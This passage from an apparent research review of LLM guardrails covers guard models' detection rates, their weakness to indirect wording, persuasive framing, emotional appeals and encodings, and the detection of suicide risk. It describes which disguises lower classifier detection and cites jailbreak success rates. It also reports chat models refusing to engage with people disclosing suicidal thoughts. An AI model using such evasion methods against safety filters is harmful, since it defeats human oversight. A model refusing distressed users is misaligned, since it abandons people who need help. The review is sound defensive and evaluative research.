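|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 15% | 77% | 94% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 40% | 89% | 99% |
| WildGuard | 54% | 88% | 99% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 59% | 74% | 76% |

Two of the three versions of each request were new text. Three of the four guard models flagged at least 94% of all blunt requests, and they would have missed many of the newly written ones if they had relied mainly on memorised prompts. They failed to recognise softer wording. WildGuard, Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard 3 8B also rank in the same order on Karne's indirect requests as on Young's new prompts.

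Karne then altered Qwen3Guard's internal activity without changing the text. He took the average difference in activity between blunt and indirect versions and added it while the model processed indirect requests. The share of these requests it flagged rose from 26% to 100%. A difference computed only from harmless requests raised the share to 96%. Qwen3Guard therefore seems to treat blunt wording itself as a sign of harm, though Karne tried this on only one guard model.

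The target model, Google's Gemma 4, also answered more of the 647 requests when they were worded indirectly (340) than when they were worded bluntly (12). A guardrail that reacts to bluntness is therefore weakest on the prompts that the target model is most likely to answer.

Karne's results don't fit well with the idea that indirect requests are ambiguous and a guard model is right to let them through. Gemma refused 344 requests when they were blunt but answered a softer version. For 297 of these, it gave at least one answer that two graders both rated as harmful with respect to the original request. *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026) tested ambiguity more directly, using instructions to robots that implied harm without stating it. People recognised the harmful intent in 82% of them, while the guards caught at most 6%. Those guards were made for chatbots, so the gap may be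 smaller on ordinary prompts. Ambiguity is still a good explanation for Young's borderline questions, since people might well disagree about whether a guardrail should block them.

Qwen3Guard's drop therefore probably has two causes. Guard models learn what harmful requests usually sound like, and Young's prompts sound different. Some of those prompts are also not clearly harmful. Contamination may have raised the public scores as well, but the other two causes could explain the drop without it.

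### Do larger or newer guardrails generalise better?

Young found that smaller versions of the same guard model did better than larger ones. ShieldGemma's accuracy was 62.4% with 2 billion parameters and 54.7% with 9 billion. But the smaller version's accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 69.3% depending on the format of the instructions, so format affected accuracy more than the choice between these two sizes. LlamaGuard-3-1B beat its larger counterpart partly because it flags far more prompts overall, including more than a third of harmless ones.

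*Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* compared large guardrails with much smaller classifiers. The small classifiers were trained on one group of datasets, then tested on held-back prompts from that group and on datasets left out of training. The false positive rates below are calculated from the paper's precision figures and prompt counts.

| Guardrail | Detection, familiar datasets | Detection, other datasets | False positives, familiar datasets | False positives, other datasets |
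|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (small) | 96% | 91% | 0.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-2 (small) | 86% | 76% | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| Random forest (word counts) | 62% | 40% | 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 73% | 50% | 0.8% | 2.2% |
| Granite Guardian 3.0 | 92% | 94% | 1.9% | 5.2% |

On the other datasets, the DeBERTa classifier caught almost as many harmful prompts as Granite Guardian, with about half the false positives. The random forest, which uses only the presence of words, lost a third of its detection rate. The small neural classifiers need about half a gigabyte of memory or less, while the methods in the benchmark that run the chatbot Vicuna need 26 gigabytes.

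The distinction between familiar and other datasets applies only to the classifiers that the researchers trained themselves. Nobody outside Meta and IBM knows which of these prompts Llama Guard and Granite Guardian had already seen. The paper's F1 scores also exaggerate the drop, because F1 depends on the share of prompts that are harmful, as accuracy does in Young's study. DeBERTa's F1 fell from 0.97 on the familiar test, where 16% of prompts were harmful, to 0.67 on the other datasets, where only 3.5% were. If 16% of the prompts in the other datasets had been harmful, the same detection and false positive rates would have given an F1 of about 0.88.

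This is a much smaller drop than Qwen3Guard's, probably because the test was easier. The left-out datasets were new to the small classifiers, but they contained mostly role-play jailbreaks and plain malicious instructions, and the training data had other examples of both. The researchers say that either the public datasets represent real attacks well, in which case small classifiers are good enough, or the datasets are too narrow to reveal the advantages of larger guardrails. The results from Young and Karne suggest that the datasets are too narrow, but they don't show that larger guardrails have an advantage. In Karne's test, gpt-oss-safeguard was the best of the four on indirect requests and the worst on blunt ones.

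As of December 2026, no one appears to have repeated Young's test on the guard models released this year. Oblakov and colleagues come closest in scale. They tested 35 open guard models, using the instructions each developer recommends. Their tests include S-Eval, a public benchmark with plain risky requests and versions of the same requests disguised by known attacks.

| Guard model | Plain requests | Attacked requests |
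|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 72% | 68% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety | 73% | 65% |
| Shieldstral | 73% | 61% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 36% | 45% |

None of these detection rates falls sharply under attack. But S-Eval is public, and the guard models may have been trained on its attacks, so these figures don't contradict Young's. Chang and colleagues found that detection also depends on the type of attack, with Llama Guard 4 catching between 49% and 100% of established jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

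### Learning from new attacks

One remedy for attacks that a guard model misses is to add similar examples to its training data. Karne fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on 450 of the harmful requests and tested it on other indirect requests that the target model had answered. Training on the requests in their original wording raised detection from 24% to 42%. Training on all three versions of each request raised it to 98%, but the guard model then flagged 16% of harmless prompts with indirect wording, up from under 1%, because it had learned to treat indirect wording as a sign of harm.

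Adding harmless prompts at the same three levels of bluntness mostly fixed this. The false positive rate on indirect prompts fell to 1.1%, and detection stayed at 89%. The guard model's average detection rate on 24 outside benchmarks also rose from 44% to 55%. However, it still wrongly flagged 9% of harmless questions that contain a violent word, such as how to kill a computer process, up from 0.4% before the training.

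Poorly chosen harmless examples can also make a guard model miss more attacks. Karne added 1,350 prompts from OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, to the training on original wording. Detection of indirect requests fell from 42% to 4% because the guard model learned to associate indirect wording with harmless prompts. Each writing style needs to appear under both labels, or the guard model will classify prompts by their style.

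Karne's method needs someone to decide in advance which styles to add. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveGuard*, instead built a guardrail that looks for unfamiliar prompts while in use and learns from them. They first tested the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard on 100 harmful requests. It caught 72% of them in plain language, 50% when a template disguised them, 20% when they were hidden in computer code and 12% when they were encoded.

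AdaptiveGuard is a small classifier based on GPT-2, with 137 million parameters. For each prompt, it computes an embedding $f(x)$ and measures how far this is from the average safe training prompt and the average unsafe one:

$$d_c(x) = \sqrt{(f(x) - \mu_c)^T \, \Sigma^{-1} \, (f(x) - \mu_c)}$$

Here $\mu_c$ is the average embedding for class *c*, safe or unsafe, and $\Sigma$ describes how much the training prompts vary in each direction. If training prompts typically vary by 2 units in one direction and 0.5 in another, a shift of 2 units counts as a distance of 1 in the first direction and 4 in the second. This measure is called the Mahalanobis distance. AdaptiveGuard treats a prompt as unfamiliar if its distance to the nearest average is greater than that of nearly all the training prompts.

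In the tests, this rule picked out 95.5% of prompts from ten types of jailbreak and, judging by its precision, about 3.5% of ordinary prompts. AdaptiveGuard then updated a small set of added weights after each unfamiliar prompt. It reached its best detection rate on a type of attack after a median of two updates, compared with four for Llama Guard updated in the same way. After learning all ten types in sequence, AdaptiveGuard caught every held-back prompt. In the experiments where it learned one type at a time, its F1 on ordinary prompts stayed around 0.85.

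These results show that a guardrail can learn a new template or encoding very quickly. But all the disguised prompts were harmful, as in RigorLLM's attack test, so AdaptiveGuard may have just learned to block the disguise. Karne's experiment with harmful indirect prompts produced this kind of shortcut, which he found only because he also tested harmless prompts in the same style.

Bassani and Sanchez (2025), in *On Guardrail Models’ Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks*, found something similar in guard models already in use. IBM's Granite Guardian models seemed almost unaffected by typos and disguised spellings in harmful requests. But they also tended to flag harmless requests with the same alterations, so part of their apparent robustness came from flagging odd text whether or not it was harmful.

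AdaptiveGuard could be especially prone to blocking harmless messages in practice. Yang and colleagues limited its main training data to prompts of under 100 characters because the toll-road company they worked with mostly receives short questions. A long but innocent message might therefore count as unfamiliar, and if the system learned from it as an attack, it would start to block similar messages. The experiments did not test for this problem because they used only confirmed jailbreaks for updates. A person could check the labels before each update, but this would slow learning.

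ZJU-Safety's *DARWIN-Guard*, a 2026 guard model built on Qwen3Guard, takes continual updating further by training on attacks that a companion system keeps generating. According to *DARWIN* (2026), the model's harmless training prompts come from OR-Bench, the same source that made Qwen3Guard overlook indirect requests in Karne's experiment. It would be easy to test whether DARWIN-Guard has the same weakness with Karne's published prompts.

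## Do emotional appeals get past guardrails?

Guard models often miss harmful requests that have softer wording or a respectable purpose. Emotional appeals, in which someone begs, flatters, threatens or describes a crisis to get an answer, look like a similar problem. The claim that emotion "works" on AI can mean that it changes a target model's answers, weakens the model's refusals, or misleads a separate guardrail. Emotion has little effect on answers to ordinary questions, but it probably weakens some models' refusals. No one appears to have measured its effect on a guard model separately from other kinds of persuasion.

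### Answers to ordinary questions

In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) put one emotional sentence before ordinary test questions and measured the change in accuracy. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the sentences, each five to eight words long, as if from a user who was happy, sad, afraid, angry, disgusted or surprised. The questions covered school mathematics, medicine, reading comprehension, common sense, social situations and general reasoning.

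For the mathematics questions, the paper gives exact figures for four models, which all got about 94% to 95% right without the emotional sentence. In three of them, no emotion changed accuracy by as much as half a percentage point. In the fourth, the largest change was a 1.8-point drop after an angry sentence. Paraphrasing the question had a larger effect, lowering accuracy by 1.3 to 7.8 points, although a paraphrase can also introduce mistakes into the question.

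Stronger emotion made little difference on medical questions, and sentences written by people had about the same effect as those written by GPT-4o. Results varied most on questions about social situations, where the same emotion could help one model and hurt another.

An average effect near zero can hide gains on some questions and losses on others. Zhao and colleagues trained a small program to pick an emotion for each question, and on five sets of questions it did at least as well as the six fixed emotions did on average. An attacker can also choose wording to suit each request.

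These results are little evidence about refusals, because a decision to refuse may depend on who seems to be asking and why, whereas the answer to a mathematics question doesn't change with the user's feelings. Zhao and colleagues list safety-sensitive dialogue among the settings they did not test. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) is more relevant because it tested seven persuasion techniques on questions about both knowledge and safety. Elaborate appeals worked only slightly better than repeating the same claim, and only in the stronger closed models.

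### Refusals

The best-known figures on emotion and refusals come from *PrompTrend*, by Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues (2025). They collected jailbreaks shared on Discord, Reddit, GitHub and security forums between January and May 2025. They altered the prompts in 71 ways and sent them to nine commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which both companies have since replaced with newer ones. The table gives the most successful alteration in each of eight categories.

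| Alteration | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Emotional manipulation | 4.9% |
| Harmless padding | 4.4% |
| Theoretical discussion | 3.7% |
| Role-play | 3.5% |
| Claimed expertise | 3.4% |
| Base64, a common encoding | 2.7% |
| Jailbreak prefix | 2.6% |
| ROT13, a simple letter cipher | 1.2% |

Gasmi and colleagues conclude that psychological manipulation is the dominant threat. Emotional manipulation had the highest success rate of all 71 alterations, at 4.9% overall and 11.2% against Claude 4 Sonnet. But these rates are for one alteration, not an average across psychological appeals, and padding a request with harmless text was almost as effective. The table also has no row for the unaltered jailbreaks, so it doesn't show how much emotional manipulation raised the success rate of prompts already designed to get past refusals.

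The paper may provide less evidence than its number of runs suggests. It reports 199,368 runs on 198 prompts and attributes the extra runs to repeated requests after technical failures. But 199,368 is exactly 312 × 71 × 9, and 312 is the number of prompts before the researchers removed near-duplicates. The results therefore probably count many prompts more than once.

Gasmi and colleagues tested the models without adding a guardrail. The companies may run their own filters on these services, in which case some of the blocked prompts never reached the model. The published rates do not separate prompts blocked by a filter from prompts the model refused.

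In *Guarding the Guardrails*, Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025) asked 48 master's students to write attacks by hand against Minerva-7B, an open Italian chatbot, and sorted the students' techniques into seven families. The persuasion family covers emotional appeals as well as logical arguments, claims of authority, repetition, urgency and threats.

Persuasion succeeded in 36 of 250 conversations (14.4%), compared with 6.4% when students used no technique and 13.6% over all conversations. It worked better than simply asking, but its success rate was close to the overall average. The comparison is rough because many conversations combined several techniques and some of the students' tasks were much easier than others. The paper's main results also don't separate emotional appeals from other kinds of persuasion.

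Other studies suggest that a seemingly good reason works at least as well as an emotional appeal. Buskila (2026), in *Trivial Prompt Reframing Bypasses Safety Guardrails in Google's MedGemma-4B*, found that making a request look like legitimate work weakened a medical model's refusals far more than pressure did. In *IndicSafeEval* (2026), a test of open models in several Indian languages, the most effective strategies included appeals to authority, misrepresentation and logical argument.

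Adding an emotional tone to already disguised requests can still produce more unsafe answers, as Xun, Jia and colleagues found in *The Emotional Baby Is Truly Deadly* when they tested models that reason about images and text.

Emotion is hard to separate from reasons in practice. A story about a sick relative expresses distress, but it also gives the user a motive for asking. If the model then answers, either the distress or the motive could be the cause.

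### Verdicts of a separate guardrail

The closest evidence on guard models concerns persuasion in general. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, used 750 harmful requests from SORRY-Bench, a public benchmark of refusals, each wrapped in an argument that answering it would be legitimate. Of the requests that Llama Guard 3 flagged in plain form, it flagged only 11% when the argument was added. Detection was low even in categories of harm where it had flagged every plain request.

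The 15 target models had a median refusal rate of 5% on the same prompts, compared with 65% on harmful requests that had only surface changes such as slang or misspellings. The same disguise therefore often worked on both Llama Guard 3 and the target models.

For three target models, Mishra and colleagues found that 366, 411 and 568 of 750 wrapped requests got past both Llama Guard 3 and a second monitor and then received an answer. Many of the answers were probably harmless. The researchers' software counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as an answer, and when a language model read a sample of 45 such replies to wrapped requests, it found harmful help in only four.

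Llama Guard 3's low detection rate came mainly from its threshold. The wrapped requests scored much lower than the plain ones, but they still tended to score higher than harmless prompts. For example, if plain harmful requests scored 0.9, wrapped ones 0.3 and harmless ones 0.05, a threshold of 0.5 would miss every wrapped request, while a threshold of 0.2 would catch them all without flagging any harmless ones.

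In real traffic, harmless prompts can look harmful. At a threshold that flagged about 1% of ordinary harmless prompts, Llama Guard 3 also flagged 37% of harmless prompts that had alarming words or a jailbreak-style wrapper. None of the harmless test prompts had the kind of persuasive argument used in the 750 harmful requests, so the experiment can't show whether Llama Guard 3 distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones when both include such an argument.

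A guard model that reasons before its verdict can still accept false excuses. *Reflect-Guard* (2026) describes one that missed 103 harmful prompts, compared with 291 for the baseline. In the remaining misses, the model typically concluded in its written reasoning that the purpose was educational or benign. False alarms rose from 34 to 142. The new ones were harmless prompts whose fictional, role-play or security-related framing made them look like attacks.

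Giarrusso and colleagues also tested whether GPT-5, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, could detect jailbreaks. They gave it only the user's messages from 91 conversations in which a jailbreak had succeeded. GPT-5 recognised 65.9% of them as attempted jailbreaks, and 78.0% when its instructions included the list of techniques.

The list has a class for emotional persuasion, but the paper reports these rates by the attacker's goal, such as biased text or false information, and not by technique. The rates therefore do not show whether emotional attacks were harder to detect. The test also had no harmless conversations, so the list may simply have made GPT-5 more likely to label any conversation a jailbreak. In a separate task, GPT-5 had to name the techniques that were likely to succeed. Even with the list, it found an average of only 26% of the technique families the researchers had identified.

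Young's new prompts included only a few emotional appeals to guard models, and some were arguably harmless. As of December 2026, no published test appears to compare a guard model's verdicts on the same harmful requests with and without emotional wording. Mishra and colleagues' results make it plausible that a long, persuasive plea would lower detection, but they don't show that emotional wording would lower it more than the argument alone.

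### Why might an appeal work?

Gasmi and colleagues attribute the success of emotional appeals to conflicting goals in training. Companies train chatbots to be helpful and empathetic, but also to refuse harmful requests. When a harmful request is part of a story of personal crisis, the two kinds of training favour different replies.

This is a reasonable explanation for target models, but Gasmi and colleagues did not test it. Their comparison with encodings is weak evidence, since an encoded request can fail because the model misreads it. A better test would replace the emotional text with neutral text of the same length. Their padding results are a rough version of this test, and the difference was only half a percentage point. Experiments that keep the disguise and change only the tone give the explanation more support, though a new tone also brings in unusual words and punctuation that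 might affect a model for other reasons.

The conflict cannot affect a guardrail in the same way, since a classifier outputs a label and has no reply to make more helpful. But dilution could affect both. If a prompt is mostly about a family crisis, the harmful request is a small part of the text, and the harm score may fall as a result. *GLiGuard* gives this explanation for some of its own classifier's errors, in which elaborate stories hid harmful requests. The explanation is an interpretation of individual errors, not an experimental result.

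The success of padding in PrompTrend also supports dilution, at least for target models. So do Llama Guard 3's scores, which fell but stayed above the level of harmless prompts, though the same thing would happen if the excuse itself lowered the scores somewhat. If dilution is the cause, the subject of the added text should hardly matter, so a paragraph about gardening should hide a request about as well as a paragraph about grief. Nobody seems to have made that comparison with a guard model. Dilution also cannot explain much if the appeal is a single short sentence.

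The training data for guard models may also contain too few emotional attacks. *GLiGuard*'s training labels include a "social engineering" class for emotional appeals, claims of authority and attempts to build trust. The paper gives neither the number of examples nor a detection rate for the class. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 assigned the label, and only to prompts already marked as harmful. If the training data contain few harmless emotional messages, the classifier could learn to treat a plea as a sign of attack.

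Karne's training on indirect requests showed how much examples can matter for that kind of wording. Examples might also matter for emotional wording, which is related but different, though this is only an inference from the result on indirect requests.

Mishra and colleagues found that a classifier's input matters as well as its training examples. They trained one set of classifiers on sentence embeddings and another on the target models' hidden states, using the same 2,000 harmful and 2,000 harmless prompts. Persuasive arguments made the embedding classifiers worse at ranking harmful prompts above harmless ones. They barely affected a simple classifier trained on hidden states, whose AUROC on requests wrapped in these arguments was 0.11 higher than that of the equivalent embedding classifier. More training examples therefore help most when the classifier's input preserves the difference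 between a request and the argument wrapped around it.

### Classifiers that do not converse

A classifier trained only to label text should be less susceptible to emotional appeals than a chatbot. It isn't trained to comfort users or follow their instructions, so a plea can affect its label only by changing the features it uses to score text. An attacker also learns less from a classifier because it usually returns only a label, whereas a chatbot may explain why it refused and invite another attempt.

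Guard models built from chatbots may lose part of this advantage. Two that Young tested sometimes answered the prompt instead of classifying it. A reasoning guard model has another weakness, because it writes its own account of what the user wants. If that account repeats the user's excuse as fact, the verdict will probably reflect it.

Guardrails that read the target model's internal activity depend more on that model. Mishra and colleagues tested Latent Guard, which compares the model's hidden states for a prompt with its average hidden states for harmful and harmless prompts. When Latent Guard read the last position before the reply, its score largely matched whether the target model refused, so an emotional appeal that changed the refusal would tend to change the score too. When it read the end of the user's message, the score was mostly independent of refusal but worse at detecting harm.

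The sentence-embedding classifiers cannot hold a conversation, but their rankings still got worse when persuasive arguments made harmful requests look respectable. Llama Guard 3, which Meta built from a general language model, lost at most 0.03 in AUROC on any kind of rewording. Part of its advantage could come from having seen the test data before, since Mishra and colleagues caution that its training data may include some of the benchmarks they used.

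### What would RigorLLM do?

Yuan and colleagues did not test RigorLLM on emotional or persuasive prompts. RigorLLM's design suggests it would handle an emotional plea better than a plausible excuse.

The rewrites should help most against emotional pleas, because a summary may drop the user's feelings and keep only the request, which is easier to classify. A claimed professional purpose is more likely to remain, because a good summary would include it.

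RigorLLM's Llama Guard score would probably fall if the prompt contained a persuasive argument. RigorLLM uses an earlier version of Llama Guard than the one Mishra and colleagues tested, so the size of the drop could differ. A high kNN score could still offset the drop.

The kNN score is harder to predict. A short plea in front of an unchanged request should leave the embedding near the same harmful examples. A long argument might weaken the score, judging by results for Latent Guard, which also measures similarity between hidden states without learning which differences matter. Wrapping requests in persuasive arguments lowered Latent Guard's AUROC by 0.10 to 0.37, depending on the target model, and more training examples did not solve the problem. The comparison is imperfect because kNN uses individual neighbours instead of averages, and RigorLLM takes its hidden states from a model trained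 to classify harm.

RigorLLM's stored examples could also make it look better against emotional attacks than it is. The harmless examples are mostly encyclopaedia questions, so they probably include very few messages from upset people. A manipulative plea would then have few harmless neighbours and would be easy to flag. A sincere, harmless plea would also have few harmless neighbours, so RigorLLM might block it too.

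## Do guardrails recognise real distress?

A guardrail that correctly detects a crisis can still do harm by blocking a sincere plea for help. Unlike a thwarted attacker, a person who has just told a chatbot about suicidal thoughts, perhaps before telling anyone else, loses the conversation when they may need it most.

The signs of danger are different too. Unlike an attacker, whose text contains a harmful request even if it is well disguised, a person in distress may never make one. They may only hint at the risk, reveal it gradually over a long conversation, or ask a factual question that is alarming only because of something they said twenty messages earlier. A guardrail that reads one message at a time cannot connect that question with the earlier disclosure, however good its classifier is.

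OpenAI reported in 2025 that over 1.2 million users a week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, according to *Beyond the Flag* (Krishnan, Ahn and Kim, 2026). Since January 2026, a California law has required operators of companion chatbots to measure suicidal ideation with evidence-based methods and refer users who express it to crisis services.

### Why a refusal can do harm

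Guidance on suicide prevention recommends acknowledging a suicidal person's distress, staying engaged and connecting them with support. If they also ask for dangerous information, a chatbot can withhold it and still respond to the rest of the message.

Some chat models sometimes refuse to engage with posts about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) gave eight chat models such posts from social media. Microsoft's Phi-4-mini declined to engage with 21% to 28% of them, depending on the dataset, and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with 10% to 19%. Most of the other models rarely declined.

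These refusals seem to come partly from the same mechanism that makes models refuse harmful requests. Goel and colleagues compared the models' internal activity on ordinary harmful and harmless instructions, leaving out anything about suicide. The difference also predicted which disclosures Phi-4-mini and Llama would refuse.

Removing this pattern from the models' activity almost eliminated explicit refusals, but the replies got worse. In a sample of Reddit posts that included every post Phi-4-mini had refused, the share of its replies with at least one fault rose from 45% to 71%. The faults included ignoring what the person had said and giving wrong information.

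### Two tests of chat models

Two benchmarks from 2025 are often relevant to this subject, but both test the replies of chat models and neither tests a separate guardrail.

In *Between Help and Harm*, Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues (2025) divide crises into six categories: suicidal ideation, self-harm, anxiety crises, violent thoughts, substance abuse or withdrawal, and risk-taking behaviour. They drew 2,046 test messages from 12 public datasets, including counselling transcripts, forum posts and synthetic conversations, and used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to categorise them. On a smaller set, the model agreed with four human experts slightly more than the experts agreed with each other.

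Five chat models then answered each message three times, and GPT-4o mini graded the answers from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate). For suicidal ideation, a 5 requires compassion, a check for immediate danger, suitable local services and a follow-up question. In a validation test, GPT-4o mini's grades were within one point of a human expert's 84% of the time, while two experts were within one point of each other 95% of the time. The table shows how often answers received the lowest grade.

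| Chat model | All messages | Suicidal ideation | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 0.3% | 0.4% | 1.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.5% | 1.1% | 2.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.5% | 1.0% | 1.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.8% | 2.2% | 4.8% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 2.8% | 6.4% | 17.5% |

The first column looks reassuring mainly because 60% of the messages involved no crisis.

Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models usually responded well to explicit statements but often missed the risk in indirect ones, especially questions that sounded like requests for information. The researchers give examples but don't report a separate failure rate for indirect messages. In one example, a user had drafted a farewell letter and asked what else to do before they were gone, and GPT-4o mini replied with a checklist for leaving a job.

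GPT-4o mini had also labelled the messages, and it labelled that one "suicidal ideation". The same model therefore detected the risk when classifying the message but missed it when replying. This supports using a separate check, though the model had an advantage when classifying because its instructions told it to look for a crisis.

*InvisibleBench* (Madad, 2025) uses 17 scripted scenarios in which people caring for a relative talk to a chatbot, some for more than 20 turns. On average, four chat models detected 36.9% of explicit crisis signals and 13.8% of masked ones, such as a carer saying they don't know how much longer they can go on. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, with 58.3% and 31.2%, and GPT-4o mini did worst, with 18.2% and 5.3%.

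These rates are provisional. Claude 3.5 Sonnet graded the replies, and Madad had not yet compared its grades with those of human experts. Each rate is also based on a small number of conversations because there were so few scenarios. GPT-4o mini's result is hard to reconcile with *Between Help and Harm*, where 70% of its replies to suicidal ideation scored above 3.6 out of 5. Longer conversations and different grading may explain the discrepancy. The gap between explicit and masked signals is more convincing than the rates, since it appears in all four models.

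Madad, whose company makes AI for carers, concludes that chatbots need fixed rules for referring users in crisis to help. Keyword rules could catch many of the explicit statements that the chat models missed, but they would catch far fewer masked signals, which usually lack obvious keywords.

### Moderation services and guard models

*An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (Nelson, Wong and colleagues, 2025) tested separate guardrails directly. It compared a filter from Verily, the health technology company where most of the researchers work, with OpenAI's moderation service and a guard model from NVIDIA. One test used 1,800 simulated messages, half of them about a crisis. The other used 794 messages related to mental health from NVIDIA's Aegis 2.0 dataset. Clinicians checked the labels in both.

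| | Verily | OpenAI | NVIDIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate, simulated messages | 99.0% | 41.9% | 75.9% |
| False positive rate, simulated messages | 0.8% | 0.1% | 24.4% |
| Detection rate, Aegis messages | 98.2% | 88.2% | 90.7% |
| False positive rate, Aegis messages | 14.1% | 10.1% | 11.4% |

OpenAI's 41.9% is low partly because the simulated crises included subjects its service isn't designed to cover, such as neglect (9.7% detected) and psychosis (20.8%). But the service also detected only 67.5% of messages about suicide and 70.2% of those about self-harm, compared with 76.2% and 84.0% for NVIDIA's guard model. These were mostly easy cases, since 91% of all the crisis messages stated the risk directly. Nelson and colleagues give no separate detection rate for the ambiguous ones.

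The harmless simulated messages were also easy. They were about things like appointments and insurance, so OpenAI's false positive rate of 0.1% is weak evidence of how it would treat someone who is sad but not in danger. The Aegis rates are probably a better guide to false alarms. Verily's filter has an advantage on the simulated messages, which its own team created, and NVIDIA's guard model has one on Aegis because NVIDIA trained it on some of those messages.

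Detecting a case also doesn't show how urgent it is. Krishnan and colleagues tested OpenAI's service on 516 posts from a Reddit forum about suicide. A psychiatrist had sorted the posts into four levels, from general mentions of suicide, including concern for someone else, to a past or imminent attempt. The researchers converted the service's scores into the same levels.

With the four levels merged into low and high risk, the service had an F1 of 0.86. That is not much higher than the 0.79 a classifier would have scored by labelling every post high risk, because 65% of the posts were. On all four levels, the average F1 was only 0.40. The service gave the highest level to 69 of the 123 posts that belonged in the second-highest, and to 21 of the 54 posts that expressed distress or a passive wish to die.

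The researchers chose the cut-offs between levels by eye. Better ones might have helped, but the scores for different levels overlapped so much that no cut-offs could have separated them cleanly. Claude Haiku 4.5, a general model that was given a clinical definition of each level, did better, with an average F1 of 0.56. The same psychiatrist wrote those definitions and labelled the posts, which probably gave Haiku an advantage.

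### Support instead of a block

When a guardrail flags distress, the application can show details of a crisis service, alert a person, or pass guidance to the target model and let the conversation continue.

Telling the target model about the risk is not enough. When Goel and colleagues added labels describing the suicidal themes in the Reddit posts, refusals fell, but faulty replies became significantly more common in four of the eight models and significantly less common in none. GPT-4o mini's rate of faulty replies rose from 39% to 57%. Instructions written with clinicians worked much better, reducing faulty replies in 22 of 24 combinations of model and dataset. When models received both the instructions and the labels, only 2% to 3% of replies to the Reddit posts had a fault. A language model judged the faults, so these figures do not show whether people in crisis would find the replies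 helpful.

Areias, Botelho and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*, built a guardrail that routes users to support in this way. It was developed at Sword Health, a digital health company, and works in three steps:

1. A small classifier reads each new message along with the earlier conversation and looks for a risk of self-harm or harm to others.
2. A reasoning model checks each flag, to filter out figures of speech and accounts of past events that involve no current risk.
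3. If the risk is confirmed, the target model receives instructions for responding, such as asking about safety and offering crisis services.

Five psychologists assessed 662 synthetic conversations. The guardrail detected 92% of the conversations that involved risk and wrongly flagged 15% of the safe ones. Its accuracy did not fall significantly in longer conversations. The estimated probability of a proper response to risk rose from 28% to 88% for the open model Qwen3.5-27B, and from 63% to 89% for GPT-5-chat. The psychologists' ratings of rapport did not fall for either model. However, real users may be less forthcoming than simulated ones.

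In *Beyond Simulations*, a study from Slingshot AI, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) examined 20,000 conversations between real users and the company's mental health chatbot, Ash. Ash has a separate classifier for suicide and self-harm risk, which displays a support banner but does not block the user. A language model searched for conversations that might contain such a risk, and clinicians reviewed the ones the classifier had not flagged.

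They confirmed a risk in 80 of the conversations the classifier had missed. The classifier had flagged 456 of the other conversations that the language model picked out. Even if all 456 involved a real risk, the classifier caught at most 85% of the risky conversations in this group.

Ash itself gave crisis resources in 77 of the 80 conversations, so the two safeguards rarely failed together. Persuasive attacks often got past both Llama Guard 3 and the target model, but a person seeking help has no reason to disguise the risk. Slingshot AI designed Ash for mental health conversations, so a general chatbot might not compensate as well for a weak classifier.

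The language model could have overlooked some cases, so clinicians also read 600 conversations chosen at random. Six involved a risk, and Ash had given crisis resources in all six. Stamatis and colleagues infer that at most about 0.5% of all conversations involve a risk and get no resources. But only 1% of the sample involved a risk, so the random sample alone cannot rule out that Ash fails a large share of the users who need help.

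### Where should the threshold be?

Suppose 10,000 people talk to a chatbot and 100 of them are at risk. Sixty say so openly and 40 only hint at it. A guardrail might produce these flags at two thresholds:

| | High threshold | Low threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Open signals flagged, out of 60 | 54 | 59 |
| Indirect signals flagged, out of 40 | 6 | 30 |
| Other users flagged, out of 9,900 | 20 | 990 |

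If a flag blocks the conversation, detecting more people at risk makes the outcome worse for many of them, because it cuts them off when they need to talk. The high threshold cuts off 60 people at risk and misses 40. The low threshold misses only 11 but cuts off 89, along with 990 others.

If a flag leads to support, the low threshold gets help to 89 people instead of 60, but 990 others get a question or a banner they did not need. A lower threshold is therefore much easier to justify for support than for blocking.

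False alarms will be common at any threshold that catches most indirect signals. If 1% of conversations involve a risk, the detection and false positive rates that Areias and colleagues measured would give a precision of about 6%. Nelson and colleagues use the Aegis results to project a precision of 8% for OpenAI's service at the same prevalence.

An unneeded call to the emergency services does more harm than an unneeded question. Krishnan and colleagues warn that overreacting can discourage people from seeking help again, and that constant false alarms wear out human reviewers. A developer could set a low threshold for asking a gentle question and a higher one for giving crisis information, and have a person decide whether to contact anyone else. This requires a score that reflects severity, which OpenAI's service does not reliably provide.

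Lowering the threshold also has diminishing returns. Stamatis and colleagues ran their language model four times on each conversation. In September 2025, requiring one flag instead of three raised the number of flagged conversations from 258 to 576 but revealed no additional case in which Ash had failed to give crisis resources.

A guardrail cannot detect some signals at any reasonable threshold because they are not in the text it scores. One Ash user had explained a private code of symbols and colours for self-harm and levels of risk, but the classifier did not flag later messages written only in that code. A threshold low enough to flag those messages would also flag many innocent mentions of shapes and colours, whereas a guardrail that had kept the earlier explanation could have decoded the messages.

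## Do guardrails hold against attackers who adapt to them?

Unlike a person in distress, an attacker is trying to get past the guardrail and can reword a request after every failure until something works.

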